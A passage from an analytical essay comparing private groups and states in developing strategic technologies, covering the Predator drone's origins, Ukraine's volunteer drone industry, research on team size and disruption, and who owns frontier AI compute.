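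By 1987 the Army and Navy were talking about buying as many as 200 Ambers. That year Congress, tired of expensive failures such as Aquila, combined all drone funding in one account, and the Pentagon set up a joint office to manage it. The Navy dropped its plan to buy Amber. The Army rejected it for short-range missions, where its endurance was no advantage, and the joint office cancelled it. Karem blames established contractors for protecting their business. The change in priorities is enough to explain the decision, but it doesn't rule out pressure from contractors.

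Karem had meanwhile used private money to develop a simpler version for export, the Gnat 750. He was still looking for a foreign buyer when a $5 million bank loan came due. In 1990 General Atomics, a California contractor owned by the brothers Neal and Linden Blue, bought the company's assets out of bankruptcy and hired Karem and eight of his staff. (Some accounts say that the assets passed through Hughes Aircraft first.)

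The government came back three years later because of the war in Bosnia. Satellites could watch any one place for only a few minutes a day, and James Woolsey, the new head of the CIA, wanted a drone that could watch for hours. In Strickland's *The Early Evolution of the Predator Drone*, a former member of Woolsey's staff recalls that the Pentagon's joint office asked for more than a year and at least $100 million. After the meeting, a junior CIA officer named Jane told Woolsey that her team could do it in well under a year with the Gnat. They had it flying over Bosnia in about six months, although a software fault destroyed one of their first two aircraft in testing. Karem, however, remembers the joint office asking for five years and his side asking for three months and $5 million.

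Besides money, the CIA contributed its engineers' years of work on controlling a drone through a second aircraft, which let the drone fly far beyond the range of its ground station. Jane's team had started that work without knowing about Karem.

In January 1994 General Atomics won a $31.7 million Pentagon contract for the Predator, an enlarged Gnat with a satellite antenna. Karem left the company a month before the first flight. The Air Force added missiles in 2001, and by 2013 the US military owned nearly 8,000 drones of all kinds.

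The Predator ended up costing more than Amber. In 1997 Rodrigues put the cost of developing and buying 80 Predators, with ground stations and other equipment, at $579 million, or about $7 million each. The Mitchell Institute argues that drones were never as cheap as their supporters claimed, because a flying prototype still needs years of expensive work before a military can rely on it. The state absorbed Karem's design much as the German army had absorbed the rocket amateurs' best engineer, but it did so through contracts and a bankruptcy sale rather than a ban.

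### Ukraine's volunteers

When Russia seized Crimea and the war in the Donbas began in 2014, Ukraine's army had few usable reconnaissance drones. StrategyPage's *Attrition* (2026) credits engineers, entrepreneurs and model-aircraft builders with starting the country's drone effort. One of the best-known groups was Aerorozvidka ("aerial reconnaissance"), founded by Volodymyr Kochetkov-Sukach, an investment banker who died in the fighting in 2015. Its members adapted commercial quadcopters, built a larger eight-rotor bomber and wrote the first version of Delta, a shared digital map of the battlefield. The military absorbed the group, later disbanded its unit, and revived it a few months before Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022.

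By then, hobbyists around the world had solved many of the technical problems. An autopilot reads a drone's motion sensors many times a second and adjusts its motors to keep it level and on course. In 2007 Chris Anderson, a magazine editor, started an online community whose members developed ArduPilot, autopilot software that anyone can copy and modify. Anderson (2018) recalls in *The Ups and Downs of a Drone Startup* that his company, 3D Robotics, began with a $500 cheque to a teenager with a garage in Tijuana, Mexico.

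Unlike Karem, the hobbyists tolerated frequent crashes. In Stanford eCorner's *Flying Under the Radar* (2024), Anderson says that his early drones crashed on every flight, and that by about 2010 they crashed on one flight in ten. Nobody was on board, so the hobbyists could learn from crashes without risking a pilot's life. In June 2025 Ukraine's security service used their software, ArduPilot, in drones that it smuggled into Russia by truck and launched at bomber bases, some of them thousands of kilometres from the front.

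The most important weapon to come out of the hobby was the first-person-view (FPV) drone. It began as a small racing quadcopter, steered by a pilot wearing goggles that show its camera feed. Ukrainian volunteers strapped explosives to these drones and flew them into vehicles, trenches and individual soldiers. One person can assemble an FPV drone at a table from a frame, four motors, a battery, a camera, a radio and a circuit board. New makers therefore needed very little capital, and hundreds of small companies joined the volunteers after 2022.

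### From the front line to the workshop

Small workshops had an advantage over ordinary arms factories because the drones needed constant changes, which a traditional contract that fixes the design years in advance can't accommodate. FPVs usually depend on radio, and Russian jammers block the frequencies they use. When a crew starts losing drones, it can message the maker the same day. The workshop tries another radio or antenna, sends a small batch to the front and adjusts the next batch based on the results. Many brigades also have their own workshops, where soldiers change parts and software themselves.

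To support the makers, the government launched the Army of Drones in July 2022, a programme that combined donations with state purchases and pilot training. In 2023 it simplified approval of new models, removed import taxes on components and allowed manufacturers a profit of up to 25 per cent on state contracts. It also set up Brave1, an agency that gives grants to defence start-ups and helps them test products with military units.

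Ukraine also rewards units for successful attacks. A crew uploads video of each hit to Delta and earns points, with more for a tank than for a truck. The unit can spend its points on drones and other equipment in an online shop. Soldiers therefore help decide which manufacturers get paid, a power that Palantir's supporters in the US Army lacked.

State orders now far exceed what volunteers could buy. Powers (2026), in *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry*, reports that by October the ministry's purchasing agency had ordered 5.5 times as many drones as in the same period of 2025 and received almost 3.7 times as many. The headline wrongly presents this as a 370 per cent rise in the country's production. Deliveries rose by almost 270 per cent, and the figure covers only that agency, while some of the country's drones go to charities and to units that buy for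 themselves.

Much of the money comes from abroad. The European Union paid Ukraine €1.2 billion for drones and missiles that October. Charities remain useful for trying out new types, such as the interceptor drones that the Prytula Foundation buys for under $2,000 each to shoot down Russian attack drones.

### How many drones, and what they hit

Estimates of production vary because they count different things, and most come from people with an interest in a large number. In 2025 the defence ministry planned to buy about 4.5 million FPVs. For 2026 there are at least three estimates:

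| Source | Date | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| President Volodymyr Zelensky | July 2026 | 10 million drones of all types a year, with a target of 20 million |
| *Kyiv Post* | July 2026 | 6 to 7 million FPVs during 2026 |
| RBC-Ukraine | November 2026 | 8 to 9 million FPVs during 2026 |

Zelensky's figure appears in *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year* (Struck-Feshchenko, 2026). The other figures come from *Pentagon Admits US Is Far Behind Ukraine in Drone Production* (Zakharchenko, 2026) and RBC-Ukraine's *Цьогоріч в Україні виробили 8-9 мільйонів FPV-дронів*.

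Drones cause most of Russia's losses, according to recent estimates. In February 2025 Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, attributed 60 to 70 per cent of damaged and destroyed Russian equipment to small drones. Zelensky said drones accounted for more than 80 per cent of the Russian targets destroyed in 2025. His figure covers a later period and includes soldiers as well as equipment, so the two estimates do not necessarily conflict.

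The Ukrainian Ministry of Defence's *Ukraine’s drones have inflicted over 300,000 russian casualties* (2026) counts 302,000 Russian soldiers killed or wounded by drones between January and 25 October 2026, about 1,000 a day. The ministry says it has every hit on video and that Brave1 checks each one. This is better evidence than most wartime claims, but Brave1 belongs to the government, and a video often can't show how badly a soldier was hurt. The count leaves out other weapons, so it doesn't show what share of all Russian casualties drones caused.

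If Ukraine made FPVs at a steady rate of 6 to 9 million a year, it made between 16 and 24 for every Russian casualty it attributes to drones. At about $400 each, that is roughly $6,500 to $10,000 per casualty. The true cost could be higher or lower, because other drones caused some of the casualties and many FPVs attacked vehicles or were still in storage. Watling and Reynolds estimated that 60 to 80 per cent of FPVs never reached their target.

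Famous successes therefore give a misleading picture of value for money, and a general who planned around them would expect far too much. *Ukraine Kills Russia’s $19M Mi-28 Helicopter With $400 FPV Drone* (Chiu, 2026) describes a hit on a target worth 47,500 times as much as the drone.

### Chinese parts and Russian factories

Ukraine's small makers depended on a much larger industry in China, which produces most of the world's small motors, batteries, cameras and circuit boards for drones. Cheaper Chinese drones had already driven Anderson's company and other American makers out of the consumer market. China has tightened its export rules since 2023, and Chinese companies sell parts to Russia too. In March 2025 the Ukrainian company Vyriy delivered 1,000 FPVs that it said contained only Ukrainian-made components. But makers of such components still import materials, including magnets and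 microchips.

Russia also began with volunteers, and its government then scaled up what worked. In 2024 its defence ministry created Rubicon, a centre that trains drone crews, tests equipment and sends units to the most important parts of the front. Russian troops were also the first to widely use FPVs that trail a thin optical fibre, which carries the pilot's commands so there is no radio signal to jam. A private workshop in Novgorod made the best-known early model, and Ukrainian companies soon copied the idea.

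Russia relied more on large factories for long-range drones. It bought the design of the Shahed, a propeller-driven attack drone, from Iran and mass-produced its own version, the Geran, at a plant in Tatarstan. *A war of drones* (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026) describes how Russia stepped up its attacks in 2026 with these and faster, jet-powered models, while Ukraine developed interceptor drones to stop them. Zelensky says his intelligence services obtained Russian documents that show plans to spend $12 billion on jet-powered and other attack drones in 2027 (Fratsyvir, 2026, *Russia plans to spend $12 billion on jet-powered drones, loitering munitions*).

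Small groups thus could no longer keep a lead in particular designs once Russia's government took drones seriously, but they have kept an advantage in responding to new threats. A Geran costs tens of thousands of dollars by most estimates, so it is still worth using several interceptors, at under $2,000 each, to stop one. Jet-powered drones are harder for small propeller-driven interceptors to catch, which may force Ukrainian makers to build faster and more expensive aircraft.

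Russian casualties have not risen in step with drone production. Ukraine's monthly count of Russian casualties stayed between 26,000 and 34,000 throughout 2026, and September's figure was only 11 per cent above January's. Russian soldiers have adapted by attacking in smaller groups, which give each drone fewer people to hit. RBC-Ukraine reports that the number of drones put an end to assaults by groups of 30 to 50.

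By 2026 it was no longer useful to describe the Ukrainian side as a small private group. Volunteers had been ahead of their own army in using cheap drones, and small companies still do much of the design work. But Ukraine's lead in scale comes from an industry that depends on orders from its government and allies.

### American attempts to catch up

The United States, which had led the world with the Predator, was slow to buy cheap drones in large numbers. In August 2023 the Pentagon announced Replicator, a plan to field thousands of inexpensive drones within two years. It had delivered only hundreds by the deadline, according to press reports. In July 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the services to treat small drones as consumables, like ammunition, and let lower-ranking commanders buy them.

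The Pentagon then set up a $1 billion Drone Dominance Program that borrowed from Ukraine's methods. Soldiers would fly competing drones in a series of trials, and the winning manufacturers would get purchase orders straight away. The first round called for 30,000 drones at about $5,000 each. The Pentagon hoped later orders would lower the price to $2,300 and raise the total to more than 300,000 drones by early 2028.

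Those numbers are small next to Ukraine's. Ukrainian makers produce 6 to 7 million FPVs a year, or 30,000 in less than two days and 300,000 in under three weeks. According to Zakharchenko, the Pentagon admitted in July 2026 that American production was still far behind.

American law makes the gap harder to close by barring the Pentagon from buying drones with Chinese cameras, radios, flight controllers and certain other critical parts. Ukraine's volunteers could order their parts online, but American companies had to find or set up more expensive suppliers before they could produce drones in quantity. They also lack crews who use thousands of drones a day and report what went wrong. Some of Ukraine's allies are trying to get that experience directly from Ukraine. Britain has signed an agreement that gives up to 12 of its companies access to Ukrainian battlefield data for developing swarms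 of AI-controlled drones.

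## What decided who led, and how far these cases can be trusted

By 2026 the governments of Ukraine, Britain and the United States were learning from methods that Ukrainian volunteers had developed in small workshops. Governments also responded in the other cases where private groups led, but in different ways and at very different speeds.

| Case | Kind of private lead | State spending ÷ private spending | Upstream public funding | State secrecy | First large customer | How long the lead lasted | What the state did next |
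|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wright brothers | demonstration | about 70 | published research only | none in practice | US Army | about 5 years | bought aircraft |
| Berlin rocket amateurs | demonstration | about 13, later 6,000 | unemployment stipends | army hid its work | none | about 3 years | hired the best, banned the rest |
| Public-key cryptography | publication | unknown | research grants | GCHQ was 2 to 6 years ahead | US government, among others | none in invention | tried to restrict it, then used it |
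| PGP and EFF's code-breaking machine | public demonstration | unknown | the grants behind RSA | NSA's abilities were secret | none | unknown | relaxed export rules, sought other access |
| Celera | demonstration | about 1 for the draft, 9 for the whole project | sequencing technology, free data | none | drug companies | 3 years at most | sped up and gave its data away |
| SpaceX | demonstration and scale | about 3.5 | NASA and Pentagon money, designs | little | NASA | more than 10 years so far | bought launches |
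| Palantir | demonstration | about 80 | CIA venture fund | little | US agencies and the Marines | at least 7 years | resisted, lost in court, bought |
| Karem's drones | demonstration | about 25 | DARPA, from the first flight tests | little | DARPA and the Navy | 2 years, then bankruptcy | cancelled, then bought from a new owner |
| Ukrainian volunteers | use of cheap drones | unknown | little | little | Ukrainian government | about 8 years | funded makers, ordered millions |

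The spending ratios are rough. The amateur rocket figure includes only money from the group's main donor, and the SpaceX ratio compares actual spending with NASA's estimate for the same rocket. The Palantir ratio compares software purchases with the cost of a program that also bought hardware. DARPA paid for Karem's Amber, so both sides of that ratio include public money.

A government was the first large customer, or one of the first, in six of the nine cases. Only Celera found its first large customers in private industry. Most of these groups therefore had the idea without the state but soon came to depend on it.

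### Six possible causes

The next table checks six common explanations for a private lead against each case. The last column refers to rules or habits that held back the state's own effort.

| Case | Cheap next step | Cheap repeated trials | Free choice of goal | Open publication | Civilian market | Obstructive bureaucracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wright brothers | yes | yes | yes | partly | no | partly |
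| Berlin rocket amateurs | at first | yes | yes | partly | no | no |
| Public-key cryptography | yes | not needed | yes | yes | no | no |
| PGP and EFF | yes | not needed | yes | yes | partly | no |
| Celera | no | partly | yes | no | yes | no |
| SpaceX | no | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Palantir | no | yes | yes | no | partly | yes |
| Karem's drones | at first | yes | yes | no | no | yes |
| Ukrainian volunteers | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | at first |

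Freedom to choose the goal is the only condition that all nine groups had, but it can't explain why they succeeded, because private groups that failed had it too. It clearly helped some of the nine. The Wrights put steering before engine power and Karem put endurance before everything else, while the designers of the Army's Aquila drone had to meet a long list of requirements. But Hiram Maxim was also free when he chose to work on power first, and so was Rudolf Nebel when he promised the city of Magdeburg a rocket that would carry a man.

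Low capital intensity is a better explanation, although it doesn't fit Celera, SpaceX and Palantir, whose work cost far more than a small business could have paid. The cost of the next step matters less than whether someone outside government will pay for it. These three companies, like the groups that needed less money, had private backers who would pay for the next step, or for enough of it to win a government contract. The Berlin amateurs fell behind once rockets cost more than their donors would give, and Karem lost his company over a $5 million loan.

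Cheap trials helped in at least six cases. Cryptography largely fits this pattern, since Clifford Cocks found his method at home in an evening and needed no prototype. The Berlin amateurs fit less well, because they tested often but seldom took measurements, so they learned less from each test than the army did.

Open publication mainly helps whoever is behind. It let Diffie and Hellman present their problem to anyone, and it gave Ukraine's volunteers a free autopilot. In the genome race, however, it was the state's side that published, which helped Celera. SpaceX, Palantir and Karem kept most of their work to themselves.

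A civilian market has more to do with how long a lead lasts than with who gets it. The Wrights, the Berlin amateurs and Karem had hardly any civilian customers, whereas SpaceX launches satellites for companies and for its own internet service. Celera and Palantir don't fit this pattern. Celera had paying customers but lost its lead because its rival gave away a similar product, and Palantir kept its lead for years while selling largely to government agencies.

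Bureaucracy explains why states are slow to adopt a technology, as the US Army was with Palantir's software, but it doesn't explain well who invents one. GCHQ discovered public-key cryptography first, even though it was secretive and then shelved the discovery. The German army and the Wellcome Trust both moved quickly, and in each a few people could decide to spend the money.

A group thus seems to do best when it can survive several failures and private backers will pay for its next step. This conclusion is tentative. There are only nine cases, and six yes-or-no conditions can combine in 64 ways, so many other explanations would fit the cases equally well.

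### Leung's three phases

Leung looked for a pattern across whole industries. She studied what she calls strategic general purpose technologies, which have many uses, great economic value and a bearing on national security. Her model has three actors. States want growth, military strength and protection from the technology's risks, firms want profit, and researchers want to pursue research. Their relations change over three phases:

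1. *Emergence and promise.* Universities and government laboratories make the basic discoveries, mostly with public money, because private investors find the work too uncertain.
2. *Commercialisation and proliferation.* Firms see a market and take over most of the funding and innovation. Armed forces start to adopt the technology, and other countries catch up.
3. *Consolidation and contestation.* A few firms dominate. An accident or a case of misuse often alarms the public, and the state responds with more regulation.

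Leung tested this against the American history of aerospace, biotechnology and cryptography. In all three, funding moved from the state towards firms, and the state came to depend on commercial products.

She found three main departures from the model. The first is that the government initially wanted economic growth from biotechnology, whereas its priority in aerospace and cryptography was security. The military took an interest in biotechnology much later, partly because a treaty banned biological weapons.

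The second exception was aerospace, where firms relied on government contracts. Because the state was their main customer, it kept much of its power after they had become better at innovating. Leung includes SpaceX among these firms, despite its independent image.

The third was public opinion. Leung had expected firms to face a backlash for selling to the state, but found one only in cryptography, after the Snowden leaks and Apple's dispute with the FBI. She had also expected researchers to clash with firms over ethics. They did so only in biotechnology, where they argued about patents and how open research should be.

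The good fit on funding is weaker evidence than it looks, because Leung built the model from earlier scholarship and what she calls "general intuition", then refined it using the same three histories. Her account of aerospace also leaves out two cases that contradict her first phase, the Wrights and the Berlin amateurs, who worked with private money long before the account begins in 1957.

She also considered nuclear technology, which she rated high for economic value and security but low for breadth of use. Leaving it out made sense for a study of general purpose technologies, but the omission removed the clearest example of a state keeping control.

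### Whether small teams have newer ideas

Small groups might also do better simply because they are small. Wu, Wang and Evans's 2019 paper, *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology*, compared teams of different sizes using more than 65 million scientific papers, patents and software products from 1954 to 2014.

They wanted to know whether a new work replaces the work it builds on or adds to it. Their measure, the disruption index, sorts later works by what they cite:

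disruption = (A − B) ÷ (A + B + C)

Here A is the number of later works that cite the new paper but none of its references, B is the number that cite both, and C is the number that cite only the references. The index runs from −1, when all these works cite both the paper and its references, to +1, when they all cite only the paper. Suppose a paper has one reference, six later works cite only the paper, two cite both and two cite only the reference. Its score is (6 − 2) ÷ 10 = 0.4.

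An earlier version of the study, *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It* (2017), reports that as teams grew from one person to fifty, disruption fell by 70 per cent for papers, 30 per cent for patents and 50 per cent for software. Single authors were as likely as teams of five to write a very highly cited paper, but 72 per cent more likely to write a very disruptive one. Nearly two-thirds of the effect remained when Wu and his co-authors compared the same scientists in teams of different sizes and controlled for subject matter.

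Wu and colleagues also looked at papers from 2008 to 2012 that acknowledged funding from large government agencies. Small teams with such grants were no more disruptive than large ones. They suggest that reviewers may prefer safe proposals, or that teams have to stick to the plan they promised. This fits the troubles of state programs, though Diffie and Hellman had a government grant when they published one of the most disruptive ideas in cryptography.

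Critics argue that the index itself produces the result. *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* (2024) points out that Wu and his co-authors relied mainly on descriptive comparisons, while two later studies that used regression to control for other differences found either no relationship with team size or the opposite one.

*Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive* (Huang and Xie, 2026) traces the problem to reference lists, which tend to be longer in papers by larger teams. Suppose the paper in the example also cites a second, better-known work. Three of the six later papers that cited only the paper also cite the second work, and ten papers on other subjects cite the second work but not the paper. A is now 3, B is 5 and C is 12, so the score drops from 0.4 to −0.1, although the paper's contribution has not changed.

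When Huang and Xie deleted references at random until large teams' lists were as short as single authors' lists, the trend reversed. They then devised a new measure that scores a paper against one reference at a time and averages the results. In the example, it gives about 0.26. Across 47 million papers, the average score rose from 0.19 for single authors to 0.25 for teams of ten or more. The new measure also separated prize-winning papers from ordinary ones much better.

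Wu and two colleagues replied the same month in *Large Teams Consistently Develop Science* (Lin, Yang and Wu, 2026). They show that almost every important paper counts as disruptive under the new measure. One paper that led to a Nobel Prize, which extended a discovery others had made months earlier, scores −0.55 on the original index and +0.61 on the new one. Of 107 prize-winning papers that score negative on the original index, 106 score positive on the new one. This happens because a reference with fewer than half as many citations as the paper itself can never produce a negative score, and most references are rarely cited.

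Lin and colleagues also found that, among papers with equally long reference lists, those with several authors were still more likely than single-author papers to be in the 5 per cent that built most strongly on earlier work. This supports half of the original claim, that large teams develop existing ideas. The other half, that small teams produce more of the most disruptive papers, remains in doubt for science. The exchange covered only scientific papers, so it didn't test the results for patents and software.

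Even if the original finding is right, it is weak evidence about how private groups compare with states. The index counts authors, and a paper from a huge agency can have just one. Cocks wrote GCHQ's note alone, while Diffie and Hellman's paper had two authors, so team size can't explain why Stanford's version spread and GCHQ's didn't.

### Money and organisational change

Many states have failed to use what they or their citizens invented. Horowitz (2010) argues in *The Diffusion of Military Power* that to adopt a new way of fighting, a state needs enough money to buy or build the technology and an organisation that can change its training, recruitment and operations to suit it. Technology with civilian uses generally costs less to adopt, because the military doesn't have to pay for all of it.

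Yale Review of International Studies' *Book Review* sets out the four innovations on which he tested the theory:

| Innovation | Money needed | Organisational change needed |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft carriers | high | high |
| Nuclear weapons | high | low |
| Battleships of the early 1900s | medium | medium |
| Suicide bombing | low | high |

Expensive innovations tend to strengthen countries that are already powerful. Those that demand a lot of organisational change give the first user a longer lead, because rivals can't catch up just by buying the equipment. Horowitz gives the example of the aircraft carrier in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018). The British navy invented the carrier in 1918 but used its aircraft to scout for battleships. The American and Japanese navies used carriers as mobile airfields and overtook the British.

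An established power can also lose ground by having too much old equipment. According to a review of *The Diffusion of Military Power* in Strategic Studies Quarterly, a new type of battleship helped Germany gain on Britain in the early twentieth century because Germany had no large, outdated fleet to replace.

The theory explains some of the cases well. Palantir's software was cheap by the US Army's standards, but adopting it meant giving up a program that many officials and contractors had spent years building. The Pentagon was slow to use small drones in large numbers, even though they cost only a few hundred dollars each. Ukraine changed how units choose equipment and how manufacturers get paid. The theory explains less about who invents something, because it covers what happens after a country has shown what an innovation can do.

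The weak point of Horowitz's theory is the idea of organisational capacity. The *Yale Review* complains that he never properly defines it, so we risk inferring an army's capacity from its success. The reviewer adds that the theory neglects how badly a state wants a weapon. North Korea, one of the world's poorest countries, still built nuclear weapons.

The statistical support for one of the four cases is weak. Horowitz used age as a measure of flexibility in 233 terrorist groups and found that younger groups were more likely to adopt suicide bombing. Gilli and Gilli, in *Authors’ Response to Michael C. Horowitz*, object that he counted age from a group's founding to 2006, even for groups that had lasted only a year. Of the 41 groups that adopted the tactic, 18 had formed after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and they may have been copying a famous example rather than adopting it because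 young groups are more flexible. Gilli and Gilli still accept that organisational problems slow the spread of other military technologies, including drones.

### Cases where the state led

In all nine cases, a private group was ahead or seemed to be. States developed other strategic technologies, and no small group came close.

The atomic bomb is the clearest example. The Department of Energy's *Manhattan Project Background Information and Preservation Work* puts the program's peak workforce at 130,000 and its spending by the end of the war at $2.2 billion. It compares the project's payroll and property to those of the American car industry. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* gives the cost up to August 1945 as $20 billion in 1996 dollars. More than half of that went to the uranium enrichment plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. The few physicists needed to work out that a bomb was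 possible could not have paid for those plants.

Satellite navigation required patience as well as money. The US military built the Global Positioning System (GPS) for its own use. Haddad's *Funding the future* cites a 2019 study that estimated the system's benefits to American companies since the 1980s at $1.4 trillion. About 90 per cent of that came after 2010, decades after the first investment, and few private investors would have waited so long. The GPS signal is also free to use, which makes it hard to earn a return.

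Stealth aircraft had no civilian market. Lockheed built the first stealth fighter, but the US government paid for it and was the only possible buyer, so a private rival would have had no customer. The aircraft first flew in 1981, but the government did not acknowledge it until 1988, so a rival would also have had no way of knowing that it was behind.

These three examples support the explanation that who led depended on who would pay, because in each case the next step cost more than private backers would spend without a government contract. Each was also a large government program, which shows that bureaucracy doesn't always stop a state.

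Money alone is not enough for a private group either. Aum Shinrikyo, a wealthy Japanese cult, tried to develop biological weapons in the 1990s. NTI's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* describes its program as the most extensive by any non-state group up to that time, and as a failure. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, led a team that studied the cult and interviewed some of its leading members for a report published by CNAS (2011), a Washington think tank. At the report's launch, Danzig stressed the importance of practical laboratory experience (Global Security Newswire, *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat*, 2011). The cult had funds, freedom to choose its goal and no outside bureaucracy to obstruct it, but it lacked skills that people mostly learn by working with others who have them.

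### How forgotten failures distort the count

Historians write about winners and seldom record the groups that gave up. Suppose 40 small groups challenge state programs, 8 win, and historians record all 8 winners but only 2 of the 32 losers. Small groups would then appear to have won 8 times out of 10, when they actually won 8 times out of 40.

True success rate: 8 ÷ 40 = 20 per cent

Apparent success rate: 8 ÷ (8 + 2) = 80 per cent

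Nobody knows what share of losing groups the record preserves, and the answer makes an enormous difference. If 80 per cent of the groups that people remember were winners, and they remember every winner, the true rate could be almost anything:

| Share of losers remembered | True success rate |
|---|---|
| all | 80% |
| 1 in 2 | 67% |
| 1 in 4 | 50% |
| 1 in 16 | 20% |
| 1 in 100 | 4% |

Adding more famous cases would not help, because they would come from the same record. A better starting point is a list drawn up before the results were known. NASA's contracts provide two short ones. In the cargo program that paid for Falcon 9, two of the three companies NASA chose delivered cargo. Of the first four small Moon landers that companies flew under NASA contracts, only one fully succeeded. These companies had NASA's money and were not competing against a state program, so their results can't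 provide the missing success rate. They do show how much worse private ventures can look when failures are counted.

Secrecy can create the opposite bias for state programs by hiding their successes. Britain built code-breaking computers called Colossus during the Second World War and, according to Haddad, destroyed them in 1945. Anyone relying on the public record in the following years would have missed them.

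The sample is also narrow. Seven of the nine private efforts were mainly American, and the United States has unusually large amounts of private capital and a government that often buys from companies. Groups in countries without either may have had equally good ideas and left no trace.

A low success rate for each group can still mean that some group is likely to succeed. If 40 groups each have an independent 5 per cent chance, the chance that at least one wins is:

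1 − 0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 87 per cent

James Evans, who co-wrote the 2019 paper on team size, draws a similar lesson for research funding. In UChicago News' *Bigger teams aren't always better in science and tech*, he says funders should "act like a venture capitalist rather than a big bank" and back many small, separate efforts, because most will fail. The figure of 87 per cent is too high if the groups tend to make the same mistakes. Maxim and Langley, for instance, worked separately but both put power before control.

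## How companies came to hold frontier AI, and what states have built

For most of AI's history, governments funded the basic research, as they had in aerospace and cryptography. Leung dates the end of that phase to 2012. By then governments had also made two large attempts to build advanced AI themselves.

### State programs of the 1980s

Japan's trade ministry launched the Fifth Generation project in 1982. The project spent about $400 million over ten years on computers that would draw conclusions from facts and logical rules, using many processors at once. The engineers produced working machines and trained a generation of researchers, but ordinary computers had become so fast and cheap that few companies wanted specialized ones. The ministry made the project's software available for free in 1992.

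DARPA began its Strategic Computing Initiative in 1983, partly in response to Japan, and spent about $1 billion on it over the next decade. The agency wanted a driverless vehicle, an automated assistant for fighter pilots and a system to help naval commanders manage a battle. The vehicle could follow a road slowly, though it handled shadows poorly. DARPA gave up on it before the decade ended, but the research helped later work on driverless cars.

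Both programs relied heavily on rules that experts wrote by hand. These rules worked badly for tasks such as seeing, which people do without knowing how. Software could instead learn from examples, but that required more data and much faster chips than anyone had in the 1980s.

### Two graphics cards in Toronto

In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and their supervisor Geoffrey Hinton, of the University of Toronto, entered a neural network in a contest to recognise objects in photographs. A neural network learns by adjusting its parameters until its answers match the examples. Theirs had 60 million parameters and learned from 1.2 million labelled photographs. Training took five to six days on two video-game graphics cards, which cost about $500 each. Its five best guesses missed the right label for 15.3 per cent of the test photographs, compared with 26.2 per cent for the runner-up.

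The Toronto group, like Diffie and Hellman, is a borderline case of a small private group. Canadian public funds had supported Hinton's work for years while most of the field ignored neural networks, but no official had asked for an image-recognition program.

Google bought the three researchers' new company within months, and Sutskever later helped found OpenAI. Universities soon could not afford the largest experiments. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) reports that the compute used to train the most notable models has grown about 4.1-fold a year since 2010, or more than 1,000-fold every five years. Rising costs had also ended the amateurs' lead in rocketry, where only the German army was willing to pay for the next step. In AI, companies and their investors paid because they expected to sell the results.

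### Who owns the compute

In 2019, the most powerful AI supercomputer still belonged to a government laboratory. It was Summit, at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, with 27,648 Nvidia chips. By March 2025, it was Colossus, which Elon Musk's company xAI had built in Memphis with 200,000 newer chips. Colossus had hardware worth about $7 billion and more than 50 times Summit's performance.

Over the same period, companies' share of the world's AI supercomputer capacity rose from 40 to 80 per cent. Pilz and colleagues searched company announcements, supercomputer rankings and records of notable AI models for systems that stood on a single campus, used chips suited to AI and had at least 1 per cent of the performance of the best system at the time. They found 501 that began operating between 2019 and 2025. To calculate the shares, they added up the theoretical performance of the confirmed systems by type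 of owner.

The count covers only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's AI capacity. Pilz and colleagues think the shares are broadly representative, but the missing systems could change them in either direction. Google says little about where it installs its own chips, so the private share may be too low. Any secret government systems would also be missing.

Governments kept buying. Epoch AI, the research group that maintains the data, finds that public-sector capacity grew 1.8-fold a year, or about 34-fold in six years, while private capacity grew 2.7-fold a year, or nearly 390-fold over the same period.

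A newer count is based on chip sales rather than known sites. It measures compute in H100 equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips needed to match its peak speed. By this measure, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI.

Most of that compute does not go to frontier AI, and OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates what the five largest developers were using in December 2025, including the compute that answers customers' requests:

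| Developer | Best estimate (H100 equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million |

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates the world's working total at about 16 million, assuming chips take three months to install. On that estimate, the five developers together used 38 per cent of the total, and OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 22 per cent.

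Their share is probably rising. If OpenAI and Anthropic began with 20 per cent and quadrupled their compute every year while the world's total tripled, their share after five years would be:

20% × (4 ÷ 3)⁵ ≈ 84%

Epoch AI offers this sort of calculation only as an illustration. After a few years of such growth, the two companies could keep quadrupling only if the whole industry built data centres much faster, and its spending is already approaching $1 trillion a year.

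States spend far less on AI than private investors do. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* counts $20.4 billion in US government contracts and grants for AI between 2013 and 2024, an average of $1.7 billion a year. Private investors put $285.9 billion into AI in the United States in 2025 alone. The two figures measure different things, and the public one is unlikely to include secret programs, but neither problem could plausibly explain a gap of more than a hundredfold. European governments committed about $3.7 billion in contracts over the same twelve years, including $1.6 billion from the United Kingdom.

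### What states have built

Many governments now want AI that they control. CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI* tracks 185 projects that governments have tied to national strategy and backed with substantial public money. About 59 per cent involve infrastructure such as data centres, and 32 per cent involve models. The United Arab Emirates and Japan account for nearly two-thirds of the disclosed investment, though the totals include planned spending that may never happen.

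Few of these projects are independent of American companies. Nvidia supplies chips for 45 per cent of the infrastructure projects. Abu Dhabi's government cloud, with a budget of $3.54 billion, runs on more than 4,000 Nvidia chips in a system that Oracle operates. Of the 25 model projects that name the model they started from, 14 used one of Meta's.

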